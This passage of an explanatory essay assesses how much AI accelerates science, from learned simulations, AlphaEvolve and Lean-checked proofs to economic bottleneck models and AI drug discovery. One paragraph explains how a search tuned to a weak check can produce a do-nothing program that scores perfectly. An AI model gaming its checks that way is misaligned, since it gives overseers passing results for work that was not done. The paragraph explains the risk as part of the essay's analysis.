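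Even that may overstate the benefit, because McGreivy and Hakim found only a sevenfold speedup for this method in a fair comparison. If the speedup were also sevenfold here, the standard method could have finished all 30,000 runs in under 20 minutes.

In their own tests on underground flow, Huang and colleagues found that no network with an error below 1% saved time overall until it had been run about 30,000 times. The case for learned weather models is stronger because forecasters use the same model every day, the ERA5 training data already existed, and the models are compared with the IFS, a strong standard method that experts have improved for decades.

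### Cheaper computing and more discovery

Faster simulations lead to more discoveries only if researchers were short of simulations and can trust the new ones. An engineer designing a wing could use a fast neural network to screen thousands of shapes, then check the best few with a standard method. If the network often ranks bad shapes highly, the checks may use up the time it saved.

There is little direct evidence that learned models lead to more discoveries. The weather studies measure forecast accuracy, which matters for decisions such as whether to evacuate a town, but a better forecast is not a scientific discovery. The fluid studies measure computing time and error. Neither set of studies counts new findings or successful designs.

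McGreivy warns against treating the spread of AI among scientists as evidence that it helps science. He moved into the field partly for the salaries and prestige, and he thinks many researchers start with AI and then look for a problem that suits it, even if that problem may already have been solved. This is one physicist's view, shaped by a disappointing experience, and he accepts that AI has advanced weather forecasting. A better test than adoption would use difference-in-differences to see whether research groups produced more confirmed results once they had a reliable learned simulation.

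## Searching for algorithms and proofs that a computer can check

In parts of mathematics and computing, a program can quickly check whether a proposed answer is correct or how good it is. An engineer who screens wing shapes with a fast neural network, by contrast, still has to check the best ones with a slower method. Quick checks let AI systems search by trial and error. They propose candidates, check them, use the best so far as starting points for new ones, and repeat.

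### Why a system that is usually wrong can make discoveries

Suppose a model proposes answers to an open problem, and each has a probability *p* of being correct. If the tries are independent, then after *n* of them:

chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

average cost of finding one = (cost of a proposal + cost of a check) ÷ *p*

If only one proposed answer in 10,000 is correct, finding one takes 10,000 tries on average, and 30,000 tries give a 95% chance of success. If each proposal costs one cent and each check costs another, the average search costs $200. If an expert had to spend a day on each check, the average search would take 10,000 working days, or about 40 years.

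The check also has to be reliable. Suppose a system tries 10,000 answers, only one of which is correct, and the check wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. It would accept about 100 wrong answers, so almost everything that passed would be wrong. If the check never accepts a wrong answer, failed tries cost money but do no other harm.

A check that gives a score, rather than a yes or no, can make the search much shorter. Suppose a solution needs three separate improvements, and each has a 1 in 100 chance per try. With a yes-or-no check, the system has to get all three at once, which takes a million tries on average. If the score rises after each improvement, the system can keep that improvement and look for the next, which takes about 300 tries in total.

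### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

Much of the early work was on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly, for example in graphics and neural networks. The usual method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that needs only seven, plus extra additions. Strassen's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be applied repeatedly to larger ones. For 4×4 matrices, this takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

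*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presents AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that treats the search for matrix multiplication methods as a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products belong in each entry of the answer. Each move adds one multiplication to the method and subtracts its contribution from the table. If every number reaches zero, the moves form a correct method, and a method with fewer moves is better.

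AlphaTensor was a highly specialised system whose neural network learned to choose among more than a trillion possible moves per turn. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in a special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev, also highly specialised, used a similar game to find faster sorting routines, adding one processor instruction per move.

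FunSearch, also from 2023, used a language model to write short candidate programs. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can edit files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer system needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions. FunSearch used small language models trained only on code, while AlphaEvolve used two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

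An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and the code that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and gives it to a language model, along with other good programs and their scores. The model generates an edit. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, usually on easy tests first, and stores it with its score. When the developers gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of drawing on stored programs, the results were clearly worse.

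The approach also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It found this method by improving a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than by searching for one directly.

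The starting program was a standard one that began with random numbers, measured how far the method they represented was from correct multiplication, and adjusted them to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve scored each new version by the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. Over 15 edits, the language models changed much of the program, adding, for example, random noise to widen its search and a penalty for numbers that were not close to a whole or half number.

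The penalty helped because a nearly correct method is useless as an exact algorithm. The scoring code rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number so that a tiny numerical error could not hide a mistake. Anyone can check the final method by multiplying out its 48 products and comparing the result with the 4,096 entries of the table that defines 4×4 multiplication. If every entry matches, the method works for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

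For 56 years, every known method that multiplied 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic and could be applied repeatedly to larger ones needed at least 49 multiplications. The new method needs 48, a saving of 2%. Applied at five levels to 1,024×1,024 matrices, it saves about 10% of the multiplications. Programs do not necessarily run 10% faster, because additions and moving data also take time. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) later presented a version that does not need complex numbers.

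Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere, when the previous record was 592. Many of the improvements were similarly small.

People did a lot of the work of setting up these searches. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made progress and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

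In one later result, we can separate the researchers' contribution from AlphaEvolve's. The number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*×*n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to some power, and nobody knows how low that power can go. It is 3 for the usual method and about 2.81 for Strassen's. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best known upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of this tiny improvement came from the researchers' reformulation of the problem and new optimisation method. The rest came after AlphaEvolve refined that method.

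### Savings in Google's own computing

Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own software, where even a small improvement can save a lot because the same code runs constantly. One problem was assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory cannot take more jobs, even if it has spare processing power. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for ranking the available machines. Engineers tested the rule in a simulator and on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search. After introducing the rule, Google measured an average saving of 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide.

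AlphaEvolve also sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23% on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because the routine accounts for a small part of it. Optimising the routine took days, whereas engineers had previously needed several months.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports a similar saving of labour. The system took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months.

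All these figures come from Google, which now offers AlphaEvolve to other companies. The 0.7% is more convincing than most because Google measured it in real use. But no comparison group of engineers worked on the same problems with as much computing power. At least one of the improvements, a simplification of a chip circuit, added little because other design software found it independently.

### Proofs by general-purpose models

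AlphaEvolve's users have to write new scoring code for each problem. Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, gives mathematicians a more general check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules. The kernel works the same way for geometry and number theory, so a model that can write Lean can have proofs in many fields checked without new scoring code.

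| | What proposes candidates | What it proposes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | Neural network trained for one game | Multiplication methods | Exact arithmetic |
| FunSearch, 2023 | Small language models trained on code | Short functions | Scoring code for each problem |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | General-purpose language models | Longer programs | Scoring code for each problem |
| Leading models, 2026 | General-purpose language models | Proofs and counterexamples | Lean, direct calculation or expert readers |

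In 2026, general-purpose models began to solve famous open problems. OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a special search program. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

Some results need no long proof. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns formulas that move each point in space to another point. According to the conjecture, a formula of a certain type that passes a test based on its derivatives never sends two points to the same place. Alpöge and the model found a three-dimensional formula that passes the test but sends several points to the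 same place. It was very hard to find, but algebra software can check it by calculating the derivatives and substituting the points. The conjecture could still be true in two dimensions.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of what an AI model and the human researchers each did. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two places in a network, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* places. For decades, nobody had lowered either exponent. Computer scientists assumed that nobody could, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

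Both assumptions were wrong. The new algorithms take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. The difference matters mainly for theory. Even for a list of a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than *n*², and the algorithm has an enormous fixed overhead that this formula leaves out.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic methods that depend on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem. It wrote 16 million tokens, or pieces of text, without human input.

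Its algorithm calculates selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. It adapts a 1982 method that breaks the calculation into a tree of smaller ones, and skips the branches that don't contribute to any selected entry. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and APSP into this matrix problem, as evidence that the matrix problem was hard. Combined with the new algorithm, the same conversions give faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

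Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other formulas and failed. After Anthropic sent them the algorithm, they simplified and strengthened it, and replaced one of the model's steps with known results. They also built a version that answers questions about the matrix product one at a time, which disproved three more conjectures for some matrix sizes.

Once the paper was finished, an Anthropic model proved its main theorems in Lean, along with all the earlier results they depend on. The main theorems cover 3SUM and APSP for whole numbers. The Lean files leave out some of the paper's other theorems, such as the versions for real numbers.

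Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that waves can focus extremely strongly only briefly, so that at a typical moment they are much less concentrated. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction.

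Here people mostly decided what to do with a finished proof. OpenAI consulted outside experts, who advised it to publish the model's proof directly, and it released both versions. Another result announced at the same time was the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how quickly a computer can solve certain logic problems. OpenAI asked three specialists to lead efforts to verify, study and explain the result. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped propose the hypothesis.

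These results are the clearest case of a method passing from specialised to general-purpose AI, although the automatic check had a different role. AlphaEvolve uses scores to guide its search, but in the 3SUM and local smoothing work, the Lean proof came after the model had found its argument. The proof was useful mainly because it quickly showed that the argument was right, so experts did not have to spend months looking for a mistake.

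It is also unclear how often such attempts succeed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to solve ten open problems would have cost about $2,000 in total. But as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems its model had failed to solve. Without that number, readers cannot work out the average cost of a solution.

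### When the check is missing, slow or wrong

Computers cannot check the answers to many scientific questions. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve cannot score the candidate solutions automatically. No program can yet reliably judge whether a new drug will help patients or whether a research question is worth asking.

When checks are slow, a system can try fewer wrong candidates. FunSearch needed checks of 20 minutes or less, and a million 20-minute checks would take 38 years on one processor. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on each candidate because it needs far fewer candidates and can run the checks in parallel. Physical tests are harder to speed up. A-Lab tried 21 recipes a day, and at that rate 10,000 tries would take 16 months.

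Expert review can be even slower. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes a model's attempts at ten research problems from specialised areas of mathematics, and notes that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without experts. A model that produces hundreds of plausible proofs a day could easily overwhelm the few people able to judge them.

A fast check can also give a high score to a bad solution. Suppose a programmer wants a faster sorting program but tests candidates only on lists that are already in order. A program that does nothing will get a perfect score. A person might never think of submitting it, but a search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest scorers is likely to find such a program.

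Google's engineers guarded against a similar problem when AlphaEvolve made a routine used by language models 32% faster. During the search, they tested each version on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

Lean is much harder to fool, but it checks only the statement written in its language. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a person must still judge whether that statement matches the original conjecture. For instance, if a user declares 3 and 5 as natural numbers, Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0. Somebody who overlooks this could write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, but the conjecture would remain open.

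People also need to notice when a paper claims more than its Lean proof covers. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on spaces that have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but differ from it in a subtler way. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists. One example is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but it does not establish the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many of these spaces.

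Even a correct proof of the right statement may not help mathematicians understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen examined one of OpenAI's ten proofs, in his own field. He complained that it contained lengthy routine preparation and that the crucial step appeared deep in the paper, presented as if it were obvious. The Lean version did not help him understand the idea. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, reported that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs.

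Understanding a model's algorithm or proof can lead to further discoveries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had to understand Claude's algorithm before they could build the version that disproved three more conjectures. If models produce proofs faster than people can understand them, understanding may become the new bottleneck, at least until models get better at explaining their results or building on them without help.

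## How much a faster step speeds up a whole project

Speeding up one step of a project, such as finding a proof, helps only as far as the remaining steps allow. If a step takes up a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, then:

speedup of the whole project = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the time the step takes | Speedup if the step is 10 times as fast | Speedup if the step takes no time |
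|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

The first row matches the earlier enzyme project, where making design ten times faster saved nine of the 100 weeks. Even instant design would save only one more week.

This arithmetic assumes that researchers do the other steps exactly as before. But a laboratory with almost free simulations might run thousands of them to avoid a few expensive experiments. Economists' models differ in how easily one kind of work can substitute for another.

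### A model of research tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large number of tasks, each done by people or by machines. The machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks to make as much progress as possible. If *r* is the amount of work done on a task, then:

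rate of progress = constant × (average of *r*^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose a laboratory does 1 unit of work on one task and 9 on another. With θ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 5. With θ = −1, it gives the harmonic average, 1.8, which is much closer to the smaller number. As θ becomes more negative, the result approaches 1, so only the scarcer kind of work counts. Jones assumes θ is negative.

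Two other quantities describe the machines. The share of tasks they do is γ (gamma), a letter that stood for a chance of success in the earlier search model. Their average productivity at those tasks is *M*. Since a brilliant machine may still be too expensive to use, the useful number is the machines' cost advantage, *C*, which compares the work that a dollar buys from machines and from people:

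*C* = (*M* ÷ price of machines) ÷ (productivity of people ÷ wage)

A laboratory should give a task to a machine only if the machine does at least as much work per dollar as a person. Once the laboratory has divided its budget in the best way, Jones's growth equation comes down to:

progress per dollar, compared with using only people = [γ × *C*^(−*b*) + (1 − γ)]^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

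With θ = −1, *b* is one half. Under the strictest bottlenecks, *b* is 1.

### What better machines are worth

To estimate how much a small improvement in machines speeds up research, one needs to know only the share of the budget spent on them. Suppose a laboratory spends $300,000 of its $900,000 budget on machines, and they become 1% more productive. The same machine work now costs about $3,000 less. That saving is about 0.33% of the budget, so the laboratory can do about that much more of every task, and progress rises by the same percentage.

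Calculus gives the same answer. If *M* rises by 1%, progress rises by the following percentage:

γ × *C*^(−*b*) ÷ [γ × *C*^(−*b*) + (1 − γ)]

This expression also equals the machines' share of spending. The rule holds for any θ, although θ affects the share. In the United States and other rich countries, about two thirds of research spending goes on labour, which leaves at most a third for machines. That third also includes buildings and materials, which AI cannot easily replace.

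Large improvements yield smaller gains than this rule implies, because machines' share of the budget shrinks as they improve. The table shows a laboratory where machines do half the tasks and at first cost the same as people for the same work.

| Machines' cost advantage | Progress, strictest bottlenecks | Progress, θ = −1 | Machines' share of spending, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same cost as people) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
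| 10 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.31 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 0% |

The strictest case gives the same results as Amdahl's law, with shares of spending instead of shares of time. When machine work becomes free, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the human tasks and do twice as much of them, so progress doubles. With θ = −1, the unlimited machine work also makes up for some of the missing human work, which doubles progress again. *AI in Research & Development*, a 2026 talk by Jones, gives a limit of two for a similar example because the laboratory in that example moves no money to the human tasks.

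The limits are lower if machines initially account for a third of spending, as in the research statistics. With θ = −1, unlimited machine productivity would multiply progress by 2.25. If AI could do only half the machine tasks, and the rest still needed telescopes or centrifuges, the limit would be 1.44.

Jones has some evidence that −1 is a reasonable value for θ. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found signs of bottlenecks in every field and a value of about −1 in the median field. But they studied how a team's results depended on its members, so this is only indirect evidence about machines.

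He also points out that statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not obviously advanced much faster since the software arrived. This is consistent with strong bottlenecks in other steps of research, but he admits that progress in economics is hard to measure.

### Why taking over more tasks matters

AI can also speed up research by taking over tasks that people do now. The next table applies Jones's formula, with θ = −1, to a field in which machines do half the tasks and account for a third of spending.

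| Change | Progress multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Machines become 10 times as productive | 1.7 |
| Machines take over 90% of the human tasks | 2.0 |
| Both | 14 |
| Machines become infinitely productive | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of the human tasks | 225 |

Improving machines and giving them more tasks have a far larger effect together than separately. Better machines have little effect while people still do half the tasks, and giving machines more tasks has little effect if they are only modestly cheaper than people.

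Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold acceleration. In this example, AI could not achieve that, however intelligent it was, unless it took over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now. Much of biology is physical laboratory work, so AI would probably also need robots.

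The table is optimistic in assuming that machines are as good at the new tasks as at their old ones. Laboratories usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the remaining ones are likely to suit machines less well.

These figures also describe only the initial jump in progress. Further percentage gains tend to get harder, as they have with computer chips, so Jones expects a one-off improvement in AI to raise growth more at first than in the long run.

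### When improvements multiply

Agrawal and colleagues reach much larger gains with a different assumption. They multiply the productivity of four stages:

research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

The first two terms reflect how likely a team is to come up with a good question and then an idea for answering it. The third is the chance that a test succeeds, and the fourth is the number of tests each scientist can run in a given time. Doubling any one term doubles the total, and doubling all four multiplies it by 16. In Jones's model, doubling the work on every task only doubles progress.

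The stages multiply partly because the model counts only the scientists needed to carry out tests and assumes that coming up with questions and ideas takes no extra staff. If the hit rate doubles, the team needs half as many tests and half as many scientists, so output per scientist doubles. If scientists spent half their time on questions and ideas, halving the number of tests would save only a quarter of their time, and output per scientist would rise by a third.

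*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses a geometric average, which lies between these two assumptions and corresponds to θ = 0. The table compares the models when one of a project's four equally expensive stages becomes more productive.

| Model | Stage twice as productive | 10 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages multiply (Agrawal and colleagues) | 2 | 10 | No limit |
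| Geometric average (Bazzichi and colleagues) | 1.19 | 1.78 | No limit |
| Jones, θ = −1 | 1.16 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Jones, strictest bottlenecks | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

The number of tests can increase without limit, but a stage's success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a hit rate of 20% can rise at most fivefold.

Multiplication describes improvements in quality well. At the pilot plant in the enzyme example, candidates that are twice as likely to work should yield twice as many working enzymes from the same number of tests. Extra candidates of the same quality add nothing, as in Jones's strictest case. So when an AI tool improves one stage, it helps to ask whether the next stage receives better candidates or just more of them.

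The right assumption also depends on the field. Jones expects very capable AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where almost every task is a thinking task. He expects much smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are a large part of the work.

Bazzichi and colleagues add that AI may change which projects firms choose. In their model, AI makes ambitious combinations of distant ideas easier, but it also helps competitors replace a new product sooner. Once AI does enough of the research, firms may switch to safer, smaller improvements, so that innovations become more frequent but each adds less.

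### Bottlenecks in the wider economy

Faster research may run into further bottlenecks outside the laboratory. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole US economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The bottlenecks they assume, equivalent to a θ of about −2.3, are stronger than Benjamin Jones's.

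Software accounts for about 2% of the economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all software tasks with infinite productivity, total output would rise by less than 1%. If AI did all cognitive work with infinite productivity, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by just under 20%.

These calculations hold the amount of other work fixed. If everyone whose work AI had taken over moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the second figure would be nearly 80%. That is too optimistic, since many accountants would not do well as electricians, but the result depends heavily on what displaced workers do next.

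Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with automation speeding up research as well as production. In their slow scenario, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across private business since 1950. Incomes in 2060 are then only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they do in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but it shows how strong the feedback can become.

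The historical evidence behind the simulations supports Benjamin Jones's emphasis on automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

However, the evidence on past automation is weak. The two economists used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when businesses automated each task. If automation was half as fast as those dates imply, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper's numbers as preliminary.

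### If AI takes over the bottlenecks too

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) argues that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". But these bottlenecks might not last. The paper's model also allows growth to explode if AI takes over every task in making both goods and new ideas.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that progress could accelerate quickly, because better AI speeds up research in several fields, advances in each field help the others, and the extra output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly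 enough.

The main dispute is over whether it will do so. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. He writes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. General-purpose models now find their own proofs, which shows that AI can take over some thinking tasks of this kind, but not that it can take over most physical tasks.

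Huge numbers of AI researchers would not remove every limit either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts and combine the results. It still predicts that automated research will lead to a technological explosion, though probably later than standard models suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly criticises models that treat researchers as interchangeable, because these models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's best researchers.

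Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity over the next decade vary partly because some leave out faster research. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.55% in total over ten years. He left out faster science because he thought large changes there were unlikely in that time. Using a similar method with different figures, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists and AI developers to their different views on weak links.

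Even a modest acceleration would greatly raise living standards over time. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level, instead of about 15 times at the old rate.

### What researchers would have to measure

To estimate γ in a real field, researchers would first need to list the tasks that lead to a finished result. They would then give the tasks to both people and AI, and count those that AI does reliably at the same cost or less. Jones suggests starting with PaperBench, a 2025 test based on reproducing 20 machine learning papers. It breaks the work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. The best AI system at the time completed 21% of the work, and newer models have probably done better. The test doesn't cover deciding what to study.

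The same comparison shows how much cheaper AI is than people at each task, but an ordinary average of those figures would be misleading. Suppose AI does one task at the same cost as people and another at a hundredth of the cost. The ordinary average of its cost advantages is about 50. With θ = −1, the appropriate average in Jones's model is only 3.3, because the first task still costs as much as before.

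The hardest quantity to measure is θ. An experiment could randomly give some laboratories more AI-designed candidates, others more testing capacity, and others both. If bottlenecks are strong, either addition alone should help much less than both together. Researchers would also have to follow the laboratories long enough to count finished results, which could take years.

Without such an experiment, economists can look at how spending responds to prices. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries this with four AI companies, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. It examines how much more computing power the companies used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. It is above 1 if computing and researchers can easily replace each other and 0 if they are useful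 only in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of computing power would not hold back AI research for long. But AI models grew over the same period, so each experiment on a leading model needed more computing power. When they measured the number of such experiments a company could run, instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to about zero. They had no direct figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used to train their models. With data this limited, even the conclusion about whether a shortage of computing power would hold back research depends on what economists count as an input.

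## Drugs found with AI: faster discovery, ordinary trials

Drug development is a useful test of how much one faster step can speed up a whole project. Companies that use AI report finding promising molecules in less than half the usual time. The molecules must then go through the same human trials as any other drug. Those trials take up most of the development time, and most drugs fail in them.

### From target to approval

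A drug project usually starts with a target, the protein the drug should act on. Chemists then search for a candidate, the molecule they will prepare for human trials. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the developers of an AI-designed drug, puts the industry average for this work at 2.5 to 4 years. Santoro (2026), in an essay on investment in AI drug discovery, gives 4 to 6 years. The company tests the candidate's safety in cells and animals before giving it to people.

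Human trials have three phases. The table uses Santoro's figures for the average cost of a trial, and the success rates combine several published industry averages.

| Phase | Main question | Average cost of a trial | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is the drug safe enough to test further? | $4 million | 40% to 65% |
| II | Does it seem to help patients? | $13 million | 29% to 40% |
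| III | Does the benefit hold up in a large trial? | $20 million, often far more | Just over half, including approval |

The review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the whole process of developing a drug at 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) gives a longer average of 10.5 years from phase I to approval.

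Only about 7.9% of the drugs that enter phase I win approval. The last figure in the table is calculated from this total. If half of all drugs pass phase I and 29% of those pass phase II, just over half of the remainder must win approval. Companies also pay for the failures, which helps explain why estimates of the cost per approved drug run from $879 million to $2.6 billion.

### Shorter discovery, longer trials

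Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, reports some of the largest time savings. *AI Meets IPF*, a paper by its researchers, gives the company's average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate as 13 months. That is 2.3 to 3.7 times as fast as the industry average the paper cites, or 5.5 times as fast if the usual time is six years.

Exscientia, another AI company, and its Japanese partner reported in 2020 that the early research on DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, took them less than 12 months, compared with what they said was an industry average of 4.5 years. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy, found no independent study that confirmed a particular speedup. Companies can also choose which projects to publicise and when to start counting the time.

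Cost savings are even less certain. For Insilico's best-known drug, rentosertib, Santoro reports that reaching a candidate cost $2.6 million. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* gives $150,000 and warns that the figure comes from the industry. Insilico has also said that the preclinical programme cost a tenth as much as a traditional one, which costs over $400 million. That would be about $40 million. These figures must cover different parts of the work.

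Trials have not become faster. Development times across the industry grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, according to Roland (2026) in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Trials took longer, partly because of slow enrolment, and *Global R&D Trends 2026* (IQVIA Institute, 2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. AI could in principle help with enrolment and planning, but any gains were too small to reverse the trend.

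### Success rates in the first trials

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known analysis of how AI-discovered drugs fare in trials. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. They defined "AI-discovered" broadly, including new molecules and vaccines, old drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs that act on a target chosen by AI.

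Of the 24 compounds with phase I results, 21 succeeded, or about 87%. Of the ten with phase II results, four succeeded. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 68% to 97% for phase I and 12% to 74% for phase II. The phase I rate therefore looks better than the industry's, but the phase II rate could be much better or much worse.

People also disagree about whether a 40% success rate in phase II is an improvement. Jayatunga and colleagues saw none, because they compared it with a historical average of about 40%. PitchBook, a firm that analyses investments, saw progress over a current average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Ten drugs are too few to settle this, since four or more would succeed about a third of the time even if their true success rate were 29%. A study would need roughly 140 drugs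 with phase II results to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 40% from one of 29%.

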